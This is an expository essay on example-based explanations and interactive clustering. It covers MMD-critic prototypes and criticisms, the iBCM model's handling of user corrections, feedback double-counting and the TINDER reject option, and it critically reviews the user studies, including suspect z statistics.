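A prototype shows what is typical of a group, but it can hide the exceptions. For example, Kim's thesis describes one BCM group that contained both handwritten 5s and 3s, and a reader who saw only a 5 would not learn about the 3s. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset, and the slides for the paper add that people tend to over-generalise from typical cases. The paper proposes also showing "criticisms", which are real data points that the prototypes represent poorly.

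Their program, MMD-critic, selects both kinds of example using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two sets of items differ. It requires a kernel, a function that takes two items and returns a higher number the more similar they are. The squared MMD between the data and the prototypes is

MMD² = (average similarity between two data points) − 2 × (average similarity between a data point and a prototype) + (average similarity between two prototypes).

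Each average includes the pairs that match an item with itself. The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second makes MMD² smaller when the prototypes resemble many data points, and the third makes it larger when they resemble one another. The program looks for the prototypes with the smallest MMD².

Suppose there are twenty cards: nine red circles, nine yellow triangles and two blue squares. Let the similarity be 1 for identical cards and 0 for any others. With two prototypes, some of the possible choices are

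| Prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Red circle and yellow triangle | 0.415 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.015 |
| Red circle and blue square | 0.415 − 0.55 + 0.5 = 0.365 |
| Two red circles | 0.415 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.515 |

The program chooses a red circle and a yellow triangle as prototypes. To find criticisms, it calculates each card's witness function, which is the card's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. For a red circle or a yellow triangle this is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, and for a blue square it is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1. The blue square's value is furthest from zero, so it becomes the criticism. Another term rewards variety among the criticisms, and here it would stop the program from choosing both blue squares.

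For real data, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo use a kernel whose value falls gradually with distance. The program adds prototypes one at a time, choosing whichever reduces MMD² the most. If the kernel meets certain conditions, this search always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score, where the score is the first term of the formula minus MMD².

MMD-critic does not form groups or mark important features, so it can't replace BCM. But one could run it on the members of each BCM group to find the exceptions.

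Kim, Khanna and Koyejo tested the idea in a small pilot with photographs of animals. For each question, participants saw six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and chose which one a new picture belonged to. The groups were existing animal categories, presented in four ways.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
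| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| A random selection of pictures | 55% | 1.31 |
| 100 pictures of each kind of animal | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays contained the same number of pictures, so the number of pictures does not explain why criticisms helped. The pilot also compared prototypes with random examples, which the recipe experiment did not do, and participants did better with prototypes.

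But the pilot had only four participants, or three according to the team's slides. Jitkrittum (2017), who presented the paper to a journal club, listed the small number of participants among the open questions. Each participant answered 18 scored questions, which gives about 18 answers for each display, so the difference between 87.5 and 75 per cent is roughly two answers. Participants also took about 20 seconds longer per question when they were shown criticisms.

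In the reviews of *Examples are not enough* that NIPS published (2016), one reviewer suggested that participants might have done equally well with randomly chosen criticisms. Another objected that the paper did not compare its method with existing ways of finding outliers. The pilot gives some reason to show exceptions along with typical cases, but it gives no evidence that MMD is the best way to find them.

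An unusual example may also do little to help people tell two groups apart. MMD-critic's criticisms for one breed of dog included pictures of dogs in costumes, which are unusual for that breed but no closer to another breed. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites Doyle and colleagues, who found that examples near the boundary between classes are often more informative than the examples closest to the case in question. For the mixed group of 3s and 5s, a digit that could be either might therefore help more than a badly smudged 5.

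### Examples as an aid to decisions

Outside experiments like these, people usually see examples next to a prediction and have to decide whether to follow it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, studied this with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. The participants estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. They had no training in judging age by eye, because clinicians normally measure the head and consult a growth chart.

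Each participant went through 65 images three times, with at least a day between rounds. They had no help in the first round, saw a program's estimate in the second, and saw both the estimate and an explanation in the third. The program made its estimate by comparing parts of the image with parts of its training images, and the explanation showed the matching parts.

The average error fell significantly, from 23.5 days to 15.7, when participants saw the estimates. It fell further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw the explanations, but this additional drop was not significant. The program's average error was 9.4 days, so copying its answers would have achieved most of the possible improvement.

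The changes varied widely between participants. With explanations, six of them improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Nicolson and colleagues publish each person's change, so we can run a paired test, which we couldn't do with the data in the recipe paper. The mean improvement is 1.4 days and the standard deviation is 4.3, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.35. Nicolson and colleagues got 0.6 from a test that treats the two rounds as separate groups of people, but neither result is statistically significant. Even the small average gain might be due to practice, because everyone saw the explanations last.

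Explanations did not clearly improve reliance either. Nicolson and colleagues call a participant's reliance appropriate if she moves towards the program's estimate when it is more accurate than her own unaided one, and does not when it is less accurate. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8 per cent of images without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, but the difference was not significant. Participants' confidence did rise, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which examples increased people's confidence in a program's solutions, but greater confidence is a poor reason to show examples if accuracy does not rise too.

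Unlike the recipe sorters, the clinicians seem to have known whether the explanations helped. Those who called them helpful tended to be the ones who improved. One participant, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the algorithm after seeing its explanations and stopped looking at its predictions. Another found that the highlighted areas often "bore no relationship to the test image". This participant knew what a fetal skull looks like, but could not see why the program had matched two particular patches of it. That does not fit a common assumption about such programs, described in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), that people will understand a decision if they can understand the prototypes behind it.

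Examples may work even less well for tables of numbers. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment on loan decisions in which people were more accurate with explanations based on features than with other kinds of help, including similar past cases. The *p*-value was 0.035, which is modest evidence given that the team tested several hypotheses. An effect of this size would raise someone's accuracy from 70 to about 77 per cent. A past applicant may have a higher income than the new one but also more debt, and the example alone does not show which difference matters more.

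Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, address this problem by borrowing a method from estate agents, who value a house by adjusting the prices of similar ones. Suppose a similar house is worth $500,000, but it is 500 square feet smaller than ours and three miles closer to the centre. If a thousand square feet add $20,000 and each mile from the centre subtracts $5,000, we add $10,000 for the size and subtract $15,000 for the distance, which gives $495,000. (Zhang and colleagues print $505,000, apparently a slip.)

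Fixed amounts like these become unreliable when the houses are very different, because an extra mile may matter more near the centre than in the suburbs. Zhang and colleagues instead go from the known house to the new one in small steps, aiming to change few attributes at a time and using the AI model's predictions to adjust the price at each step. In their user study, people were more accurate with these step-by-step adjustments than with unadjusted examples, examples with fixed adjustments, or a linear formula fitted to the examples. All four methods start from examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether unadjusted examples are better than no explanation.

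## How a user corrects the model and how it answers

People in these experiments could use the examples they saw but could not change them. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of BCM that lets users make changes. The user corrects prototypes and subspaces on the screen, and the program regroups the data and shows a message if the data conflict with her corrections.

### What the user can change

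The screen shows one group per row. The prototype is on the left, next to a list of its features, and the other members of the group are on the right. Every feature has a check mark, and the features in the group's subspace also have a star. The user can click a check mark to add or remove the star. She can also click another member of a group and make it the prototype of any group. After each change, the program prompts her to say whether she is "somewhat confident" or "very confident". It stores her changes until she clicks "rerun", and then regroups the data.

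Kim built a similar screen for teachers of Python. Its prototypes are students' programs, with red boxes around the important keywords. Buttons above each program let the teacher promote it to prototype or demote it.

The user needs some familiarity with the data but no knowledge of machine learning. Kim and colleagues give the example of patents, which can each take a long time to study. Someone who knows a milestone patent well can make it the prototype of a group and mark its important features. Some earlier systems required more technical input, such as numerical weights for the keywords of a topic.

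In iBCM, the prototypes *p*, the indicators *ω* and the prior probabilities *q* are interacted latent variables, which are hidden variables that both the data and the user's feedback determine. Unlike observed variables, such as the colour of a card, they can change with every correction. A confident user can also overrule the values the program would infer from the data, which is not possible with ordinary hidden variables. BCM has a single *q*, the prior probability that any given feature is important, whereas iBCM has a separate *q(s,j)* for each feature *j* of each group *s*, so advice about one feature need not affect the others.

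When the user clicks "rerun", the program takes three steps:

1. It changes *q* or *ω* to reflect the feedback.
2. It resets the assignments *z*, which record the group of each feature of each observation, to values that fit the feedback.
3. It runs the Gibbs sampler from there.

### How confidence changes the effect

If the user is very confident, the program sets *ω(s,j)* to the value she chose, 1 for important or 0 for unimportant, and the sampler redraws only the assignments. The data can still affect which items join the group, but not which features are important to it.

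If she is somewhat confident, the program changes only the prior probability:

*q(s,j)* = min(1, *H* × *q₀*).

Here *q₀* is 0.8 and *H* is a constant greater than 1. The sampler then redraws both the subspaces and the assignments, so strong evidence in the data can outweigh the user's advice.

This only works if *H* is small. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, any *H* of 1.25 or more makes *q* equal to 1. The weight for leaving a feature out of the subspace is multiplied by 1 − *q*, so it becomes zero and the sampler marks the feature as important whatever the data. "Somewhat confident" then fixes the feature as firmly as "very confident". Kim and colleagues do not report the *H* they used. The table shows how much the result depends on *H* for a group of ten cards with a red prototype, three possible colours, λ = 1 and *c* = 50. Each entry is the chance that the program marks colour as important.

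| Red, yellow, blue | No feedback | *H* = 1.1 | *H* = 1.2 | *H* = 1.25 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1 |

The printed rule also only raises *q*, although users can mark a feature as unimportant. Taken literally, it would make the program more likely to treat colour as important when a user is somewhat confident that colour does not matter. In the middle row with *H* = 1.2, the chance would rise from 39 to 80 per cent. The program presumably handled this case more sensibly, but neither the report nor Kim's thesis gives a rule for it.

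A simple repair would be to change the odds instead of the probability. A *q* of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying the odds by six gives 24 to 1, or a *q* of 0.96, and dividing them by six gives 2 to 3, or a *q* of 0.4. Advice would then have the same strength in both directions, and *q* would never reach 0 or 1.

The program prompts the user for her confidence when she promotes a prototype, but the two rules cover only features. The sampler doesn't redraw the prototypes after feedback, so a new prototype seems to stay in place however unsure she was.

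Designers of interactive topic models, in which users adjust groups of words like those in LDA, face a similar choice between firm and soft feedback. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) used simulations to compare methods that turn feedback into constraints with methods that turn it into priors. It measured control by how closely the result of a change matched what the user would expect. Priors gave better control but worse topics than constraints. These methods differ from iBCM's, but the result is a reason to doubt that firmer feedback always gives the user more control.

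### Why the program resets the assignments

Changing *q* or *ω* alone may not lead to groups that fit, because the sampler moves one feature at a time and can stay for a very long time in a grouping that is only locally good.

Suppose there are 800 cards, 200 each of red circles, red triangles, yellow circles and yellow triangles, and the program has grouped them by colour. Group A contains the red cards, and its prototype is a red circle. Group B contains the yellow cards, and its prototype is a yellow triangle. The user wants to group the cards by shape instead. In both groups she removes the star from colour, adds one to shape, and says each time that she is very confident. She then clicks "rerun".

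With λ = 1, *c* = 50 and α = 0.01, grouping by shape is now more than 10²⁷ times as probable as grouping by colour. To get there, the sampler has to move the red triangles to B and the yellow circles to A. When it redraws the group for the shape of a red triangle, the weights are

- for group A, 1.01 × 200/451 = 0.448;
- for group B, 0.01 × 251/452 = 0.0056.

The shape moves to B only about once in 80 draws, because the card's colour is still in A and a low α keeps the features of one card together. If the shape does move, the colour follows it only one time in five, because B contains no other red cards. Otherwise the colour soon pulls the shape back to A. Even a red triangle that has moved completely will usually return for the same reason. The user would probably click "rerun" and get her old groups back.

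The reset avoids this by starting the sampler close to what the user wants. For each feature she has marked as important, the program finds the observations that share the prototype's value and assigns that feature in each of them to the prototype's group. It assigns everything else at random. In the example, the shapes of all the circles go to A, the shapes of all the triangles go to B, and the colours are split at random between the two groups. If the program redraws the colours next, each has a 99 per cent chance of going to the same group as the shape on its card. After one pass, nearly all the circles are in A and nearly all the triangles are in B.

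The order of redrawing matters. If the program redraws the shapes first, a triangle whose colour was assigned to A has an 18 per cent chance of having its shape assigned there too, and each triangle for which this happens raises the chance for the next. Kim and colleagues do not specify an order.

The printed formula for the reset has the same problem with negative feedback as the rule for *q*. It applies to every feature the user has changed, including those she marked as unimportant. In the example, it would send the red values to A and the yellow ones to B, which would partly restore the grouping she wanted to remove. Kim's written explanation mentions only important features, so this is probably another slip. The formula also gives two answers if a user marks colour as important in two groups that both have red prototypes.

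Kim compares the reset to restarting the sampler from many random points and keeping the run that suits the user best. The reset is much quicker, but it also scatters groups that the user was happy with. Those groups keep their prototypes, which should attract similar members again, though not necessarily the same ones. In *Interactive Topic Modeling*, Hu, Boyd-Graber and Satinoff let users require certain words to appear in the same topic, and their program removes only selected parts of the sampler's current state.

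How much users mind such side effects is unclear. *Designing for the Human in the Loop* compares three interactive topic models. Participants disliked slow updates most, then updates that did not follow their feedback. They were divided about unexpected changes elsewhere in the model, which some liked.

### How the program reports a conflict

After regrouping the data, iBCM checks whether the new groups and subspaces agree with the feedback. If they don't, it can produce two kinds of message.

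One kind of answer describes the members of a group. The program takes the items whose largest share is in that group and looks for features on which they agree or differ. For example, it might report that 101 items in group 1 have different values of feature A, but most have the same value of feature B. A user who had marked A as important would learn that the group did not form around it, but would not learn why.

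The other kind uses the probabilities of the prototypes and subspaces. The program calculates which features are most likely to be important to the group, using the same weights as the sampler, and compares them with the user's choices. Suppose she has insisted that colour matters in a group of ten cards, six red, two yellow and two blue, whose prototype is red. Without her feedback, the chance that colour is important would be 0.07. If all ten cards are circles and there are three possible shapes, the chance that shape is important is 0.995. The program could then report that shape seems more important than colour.

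If the user was only somewhat confident, the sampler may go against her feedback. If it does, the program points out the disagreement and suggests that she repeat the feedback with high confidence if she feels strongly. In Kim's example, the user called a feature unimportant, and in that case the printed rule for *q* would help cause the disagreement. For a feature she called important, this message could never appear if *H* were 1.25 or more.

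iBCM can produce these messages because the user's corrections are statements about the model's own variables. When she marks colour as important, she sets *ω* for colour, and the model already has a formula for how probable that value is. Kim and colleagues contrast this with systems in which people teach a classifier by giving it examples, but the classifier works with averages of the examples' features. They argue that this mismatch can make the system incorporate the feedback inconsistently. It would also make a conflict harder to explain, because the system would have to translate between averages and examples.

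Like BCM's subspaces, the messages can highlight a feature that all the groups share. The probabilities behind them also describe only the current groups. Once the 800 cards are grouped by shape, each group is half red and half yellow, and nothing in it shows that the cards could be sorted just as neatly by colour. A message can therefore show that a feature fits a group badly, but not that a completely different grouping would be better.

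### Overconfidence, forgotten feedback and a fixed number of groups

A very confident user can overrule the data even when she is wrong. In Kim's example, a user marks the length of a film as important, although length may not divide films into useful groups. The program follows her choice, and the groups may look quite different from what she expected. It then explains the discrepancy but keeps her choice until she changes it. If a user always answers "very confident", the data have no influence on the features she marks.

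Kim also notes that iBCM uses feedback only to update the current solution, while a person who uses it repeatedly for the same purpose may want it to store her preferences. She suggests fixing certain features permanently or adding a variable that records what the user prefers. Even within a session, it is unclear how long a correction lasts, because a "somewhat confident" correction makes the sampler redraw the subspaces, and the published rules do not exempt features that the user fixed earlier. *A User-Centered, Interactive, Human-in-the-Loop Topic Modelling System* (Fang, Alqazlan and colleagues, 2023) later described a system whose users can record every step and compare the results. This would help someone return to an earlier grouping, but it would not teach the model her preferences.

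The number of groups is fixed as well. A teacher who finds an unusual solution can make it a prototype, but only by replacing an existing one. Kim proposes letting users add a group with a prototype of their choice. The program would move similar items into the new group and leave the rest in place. She expects this to be slow for large datasets and suggests starting with a random half of the data.

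### Counting the same evidence twice

A more subtle problem arises when the user's advice comes from the data on her screen. Suppose she notices that eight of the ten cards in a group are red, so she marks colour as important. The sampler has already counted those eight cards. If the program raises *q* because of her advice and then counts the cards again, the same evidence influences the result twice.

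Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, trace this problem to systems that show the user the training data or a summary of them, ask for her opinion, and then treat that opinion as independent of the data. This can cause overfitting, where the model learns accidental patterns in the training data and makes worse predictions about new cases.

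To fix this, they estimate what the user knows beyond what the system has shown her. They assume she starts from the displayed probability and updates it with her own knowledge by Bayes' theorem. The system can then reverse the calculation by dividing her stated probability that the feature is relevant by the displayed one, and doing the same for the probabilities that it is irrelevant. The ratio of the first result to the second shows how strongly her own knowledge favours relevance.

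For example, suppose the system displays a probability of 0.8 that a word is relevant, and the user answers 0.9. The two ratios are 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so her own knowledge favours relevance by a factor of 2.25. Multiplying the displayed odds of 4 to 1 by 2.25 gives 9 to 1, or 0.9, which is the answer she gave. A naive system that treated her 0.9 as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 9 to get 36 to 1, or 0.97. If she agreed with the displayed 0.8, the naive system would raise the probability to 0.94, while the corrected one would keep it at 0.8.

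Daee and colleagues tested this on reviews of kitchen products. A program predicted star ratings from 824 words and phrases after training on only 500 reviews. Participants used sliders to estimate how relevant 70 of these keywords were. The sliders started at zero for one group and at the program's own estimates for the other. Of the 48 participants, 45 gave usable answers. The table shows the program's mean squared error on 4,649 new reviews.

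| | Sliders started at zero | Sliders started at the program's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 1.835 | 1.835 |
| Feedback used directly | 1.749 | 1.744 |
| Feedback corrected for double use | not tested | 1.705 |

Feedback helped in both groups, and the correction made the improvement about 40 per cent larger. It reduced the error for all 22 participants who had seen the program's estimates. Their answers also correlated more strongly with those estimates than the other group's did (0.46 compared with 0.33), which suggests that seeing the estimates influenced them.

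It is less clear why the correction works. Ten of the 22 participants said they had paid little attention to the estimates, and the correction reduced the error for them too, though by less on average. They may have been influenced without noticing. But the correction also gives extra weight to answers that contradict the program. The program gave "recommend" a probability of 0.16 and participants gave it 0.74 on average, a gap the correction would treat as very strong knowledge. This extra weight might improve predictions even if nobody had looked at the estimates. Daee and colleagues could have tested this by dividing the other group's answers by the program's estimates, which those participants never saw.

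They also acknowledge that people don't combine evidence as neatly as Bayes' theorem requires. Someone who sees a slider at 0.16 may leave it closer to that value than she otherwise would, a tendency known as anchoring. Participants who saw the program's 0.16 for "recommend" rated it ten points lower than those whose sliders started at zero, although zero may have been an anchor too.

How much this matters for iBCM depends on what the user's feedback means. *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction* (2016), an earlier paper by Daee and three colleagues, distinguishes systems that try to learn a user's preferences from those that use an expert's knowledge as additional evidence. A person who wants her cards sorted by shape is stating a preference, and nothing she saw on the screen can make it wrong. A doctor who marks blood pressure as important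 to a group of patients may be making a claim about the disease, and her advice should count for less if she got the idea from the patients on the screen.

iBCM does not ask which of these the user means. Its interface would also have to change before it could use Daee and colleagues' correction, because it displays a star instead of a probability and offers the user only two levels of confidence.

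### Rejecting a grouping instead of correcting it

iBCM requires the user to know what should change. Srivastava, Zou and Sutton (2016), in *Clustering with a Reject Option*, designed a method for people who can see that a grouping is unhelpful but can't say how to improve it. In its simplest form, which Srivastava, Zou and colleagues (2016) describe in a workshop paper of the same title, the user rejects the whole grouping and the program produces a different one that still fits the data well. They call the method TINDER.

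The program treats each rejection as information about the user's prior beliefs that she could not have written down in advance. If θ stands for the parameters of a grouping, the prior after several rejections is proportional to

(original prior of θ) × exp(−β × total similarity of θ to the rejected groupings).

The constant β determines how strongly a rejection counts. TINDER measures the similarity of two groupings by mutual information, which is how much you learn about an item's group in one grouping by knowing its group in the other. This doesn't depend on what the groups are called, so the program can't satisfy the user by returning the old grouping with the labels A and B swapped.

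Grouping by colour and grouping by shape fit the eight cards from the beginning equally well. The mixed grouping, which puts red circles and yellow triangles together, is 36 times less probable. Suppose the user rejects the grouping by colour. Its mutual information with itself is ln 2, or 0.69, so with β = 10 its probability falls by a factor of 1,024. The other two groupings have no mutual information with it and keep their probabilities, so the program now groups by shape. If the user rejects that too, the mixed grouping becomes the most probable, because the prior includes all earlier rejections and the program does not go back to grouping by colour.

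In their fuller version, Srivastava and colleagues let the user accept, reject or express no opinion about each group. They tested it with a simulated user who rejected any group in which fewer than half the items had the same true label. On 10,000 small photographs from ten categories, purity, which measures how well the groups match the true labels, reached 0.93 after about four rounds of feedback. The best result from the same number of random restarts was 0.89. On photographs of faces, purity for gender rose from 0.87 to 0.93, but purity for the direction of the face stayed at 0.44.

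These results show that the program responds to consistent feedback, but the simulated user had access to the same labels that determined the score. A real user may change her mind as she explores the data. Rejecting everything produced much more varied groupings than random restarts did, but in the workshop paper those groupings had lower purity.

A rejection in TINDER gives the program much less information than a correction in iBCM. A user who knows she wants to sort by shape can tell iBCM with a few clicks, but in TINDER she may have to reject several groupings before the right one appears. TINDER also has no equivalent of iBCM's messages. A user who rejects a grouping makes no claim about which features matter, so the program has nothing to check against the data.

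## What the tests of the interactive model found

TINDER's only test used a simulated user, but Kim and colleagues tested iBCM with people. In one experiment, participants sorted simple shapes. In a pilot and a later study, teachers used iBCM to explore their students' programs.

### Sorting shapes

After a practice set, the 24 participants each worked through eight sets of shapes. Kim and colleagues built the sets so that several groupings fitted equally well, as grouping by colour and by shape did with the eight cards. Items in the first four sets varied in shape and pattern, and items in the other four also varied in colour. Every feature had two possible values, which were equally common in half of the sets.

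Each set involved four steps:

1. The participant looked at the items in random order and said how she wanted to group them, for example by shape.
2. The program showed her a grouping from BCM, and she rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the one she wanted.
3. She corrected the grouping with iBCM, clicking "rerun" up to 50 times.
4. When she was satisfied, she rated the result on the same scale.

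The ratings rose significantly for all eight sets (*p* < 0.001 for each). The table gives the reported test statistic, *z*. A larger *z* means that such a rise would be less likely by chance.

| Set | Features | Groups | Values equally common | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | yes | 6.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | no | 6.09 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | yes | 6.13 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | no | 6.08 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | yes | 6.09 |
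| 6 | 3 | 4 | no | 6.08 |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | yes | 6.11 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | no | 6.11 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the data made no difference to how well iBCM worked. This doesn't follow from the values of *z*, which reflect how consistently the ratings rose, not how far. If every participant went from 2 to 3 on one set and from 1 to 5 on another, *z* would be the same for both. Comparing easy and hard sets would require the average ratings, or the time and number of reruns each set took, and the team published none of these.

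Kim's thesis gives the only figure on effort, a maximum of 31 reruns. The biggest sets had five groups and three features, so the screen showed only 15 check marks. At least one participant reran the program about twice as many times as there were features to mark. She may have been exploring or struggling to get the grouping she wanted.

### What the ratings measure

The experiment tested whether people can get the grouping they ask for. This was worth testing because the published rules for handling feedback, taken literally, would sometimes do the opposite of what the user wanted. The higher ratings suggest that the working program handled feedback better than those rules would.

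The ratings measure control and satisfaction, and a person can have both without understanding the model. Nobody asked the participants to predict where a new item would go or to explain why two items were in the same group. The recipe experiment came closer to testing understanding, because its participants had to assign new dishes to the model's groups.

The procedure also favoured a high second rating. Participants rated a grouping that they had just spent time correcting, and they could keep correcting it until they were satisfied, up to a limit of 50 reruns. Kim and colleagues report that everyone was satisfied before reaching that limit. Almost any tool that eventually produced the right grouping would get a high second rating under this procedure.

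Participants might have done well even with a button that only restarted BCM at random, without changing any prototypes or subspaces themselves. In the first set, the two best groupings were by shape and by pattern. If each restart produced one of these with equal probability, a participant who clicked five times would have a 97 per cent chance of seeing the one she wanted. With three groups and two features, there are four equally good groupings, and ten clicks would give her a 94 per cent chance if each were equally likely. The experiment didn't test such a button, so it doesn't show how much the ability to make specific corrections contributed.

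The test also barely examined how iBCM balances the user's feedback against the data. The best groupings were tied, so someone who wanted to group by shape instead of pattern was choosing a grouping that fitted the data just as well. iBCM produces messages when feedback and data conflict, but there would have been little conflict to report. It remains unknown whether those messages help people, or how satisfied users are when they insist on a feature that divides the data badly.

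### A problem with the statistics

The values of *z* in the table are too large for the test that Kim and colleagues say they used. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the changes in participants' ratings by size, then gives each rank a plus sign if the rating rose or a minus sign if it fell. *z* is the sum of the signed ranks divided by the square root of the sum of their squares.

The *z* statistic is largest when every rating rises by the same amount. All *n* changes then share the same rank *r*, so the sum is *nr*, the divisor is *r*√*n*, and *z* is √*n*. For 24 participants, the maximum is √24, or 4.9. If the ratings all rose by different amounts, *z* would be 4.3. A *z* of 6.13 would need at least 38 participants.

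The number of participants is unclear. The text gives 24, but the caption of the design table describes four groups of four, or 16 in total. With 16 participants, *z* could not exceed 4.

The team may have run the Wilcoxon rank-sum test by mistake. It has a similar name but treats the first and second ratings as if they came from different people. If all 24 second ratings were higher than all 24 first ratings, this test would give a *z* between 5.9 and 6.9, depending on how many ratings are equal. All eight reported values fall in this range.

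This explanation requires nearly all the first ratings to have been low. But if BCM chose at random between the two best groupings of the first set, about half the participants should have got the one they wanted straight away. They would have had no reason to raise their ratings, and the rank-sum test would have given a *z* of only about 4. Kim and colleagues do not say how the program chose the grouping it showed first. If it was designed not to show the one the participant had asked for, that design caused part of the rise in the ratings.

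The main finding probably holds despite these problems. A *p*-value below 0.001 requires a *z* of about 3.3, which is possible with either 24 or 16 participants. Even a much simpler test, which only counts how many ratings rose, would give such a *p*-value if 21 out of 24 did, or 15 out of 16. Ratings that produced a *z* of 6.1 in a rank-sum test would easily pass this simpler test. It is therefore reasonable to believe that most participants preferred the corrected groupings, but the reported *z* values should not be used for anything else, such as estimating the effect size.

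### Preparing students' programs

Students' programs are harder to group than shapes because it is less obvious what the features should be. Two students may write the same loop but name the counter differently, *i* in one and *k* in the other, and a word-by-word comparison would count this as a difference. Replacing "for" with "while" also changes one word, but it may change how the loop works.

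*OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that removes many of the superficial differences between students' programs. The system runs each program on a test case and records the values that each variable takes. If *i* and *k* both take the values 0, 1 and 2 in that order, it treats them as the same variable and gives both the name that students most often chose. It then groups programs that have the same lines, even if the lines are in a different order. In a study with 24 teaching assistants, participants got an overview of the solutions more quickly with OverCode than with an ungrouped list, and the feedback they wrote with it was relevant to more students.

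Elena Glassman, who led the work on OverCode, also helped develop iBCM. In her doctoral thesis, *Clustering and Visualizing Solution Variation in Massive Programming Classes* (2016), she explains why she combined the two. OverCode sorts solutions into a few large groups and many small ones. In one exercise, where students had to raise a number to a power, a single group contained 1,538 solutions. But one differing line is enough to separate two programs, so there can be more small groups than a teacher has time to read. Glassman hoped that BCM would find common themes among the small groups.

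The team turned each of OverCode's cleaned-up programs into a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the word "while" or the variable *listA* occurs in it. BCM can handle these lists easily, but they leave out the order of the words, so two programs that use the same words in different orders have identical lists.

It also limits the feedback a teacher can give iBCM, because she can only mark words that occur in a prototype. She can click "assert", a Python command often used to check input, to find the students who check theirs, but she has nothing to click to find the students who don't, because the relevant feature is a missing word.

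Glassman also notes that teachers often disagree about how to group the same solutions, so no single grouping is likely to suit most of them. This is a good argument for letting each teacher make her own corrections, but Glassman also tried using LDA to group parts of programs, so that teachers would not have to agree on where a whole program belongs. She writes that it is still unclear whether BCM or LDA is easier to interpret for this purpose. The recipe experiment favoured BCM, but her caution suggests that this result may not carry over to programs.

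### The pilot with three teachers

Kim and colleagues first tried the combined system with three teachers of introductory Python. The teachers had to write a marking scheme and helpful comments for the students. Each did this with the students' original programs, with OverCode's cleaned-up versions, and with those versions grouped by iBCM.

In a questionnaire, the teachers said that iBCM let them give feedback on a larger share of the submissions. They liked starting from a few prototypes instead of an endless list, and being able to look for another prototype if they disliked one. One teacher said that seeing a keyword inside a real program helped her work out what the student was trying to do, which helped her decide which keyword to select. This supports combining examples with important features, although it is one person's comment.

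Some other comments suggest that teachers used iBCM as a search tool. One enjoyed picking keywords to see "how common they were", and another, who had used iBCM first, missed being able to do this in the other two displays. A search box that counted the programs containing a given word would provide the same information without clustering.

The pilot also could not separate the effect of the groups from the effect of being able to change them, because only the iBCM display grouped the programs around prototypes and only it was interactive. A teacher who preferred it might have liked fixed groups just as much.

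Two problems came up. The teachers wanted to work with the structure of the code as well as keywords. They were also confused when a group contained even one program that did not seem to belong. A probabilistic model will often produce such groups, because an item only has to fit its group better than the others. Kim and colleagues suggest introducing iBCM as a tool for discovery instead of organisation, so that teachers would not expect every group to be tidy.

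### Twelve teachers and a stronger comparison

For her thesis, Kim ran a larger study with twelve people who had taught introductory Python, using a task that followed this suggestion. She asked the teachers to imagine preparing a class to review a homework assignment and to list all the approaches the students had taken as "discoveries". She told them not to group or mark the programs, so the study doesn't show whether iBCM helps with marking, which was the original reason for building the system.

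Kim compared iBCM with a version of BCM that had a button for switching to a new grouping. She had prepared thirty groupings in advance by restarting the sampler from different random points. The shapes experiment had no such comparison. Both tools marked the important keywords in their prototypes and let the teacher change the grouping, but only iBCM let the teacher decide how to change it.

Each teacher worked on five assignments, the first for practice. She had two minutes to think of her own solutions and then ten minutes to explore the students' programs with one of the tools. After using both tools, she filled out a survey comparing them, and then repeated the process with two more assignments. Kim varied the order of the tools and balanced the assignments across the teachers.

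It is unclear how many solutions each assignment had. Kim reports that the teachers explored 554 solutions from 48 homework assignments. If these were 48 different assignments, each had only about 12 solutions, which a teacher could read in ten minutes without any groups. But twelve teachers with four scored assignments each also makes 48, so this may be the number of sessions. If there were only four different assignments, each had about 140 solutions, which would fit better with Kim's description of teachers exploring hundreds of submissions.

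### The survey

The survey had 15 questions, and Kim publishes the results for 11 of them. For most, the teachers compared iBCM with the other tool on a scale from "much less" to "much more". For the last two in the table, they rated how much they agreed with a statement about iBCM. Kim tested whether the answers to each question differed from the neutral midpoint.

| What the teachers judged | *p*-value |
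|---|---|
| Liking the tool | below 0.01 |
| Satisfaction with their own performance | below 0.01 |
| Productivity | 0.09 |
| Contribution to completing the task | below 0.04 |
| Help in exploring the full range of submissions | below 0.001 |
| Help in discovering different types of submission | below 0.004 |
| Reliance on the tool | 0.085 |
| Usefulness in identifying important features | below 0.008 |
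| Number of different types of submission seen | 0.35 |
| Changing the important features was helpful | below 0.001 |
| Changing the prototypes was helpful | below 0.008 |

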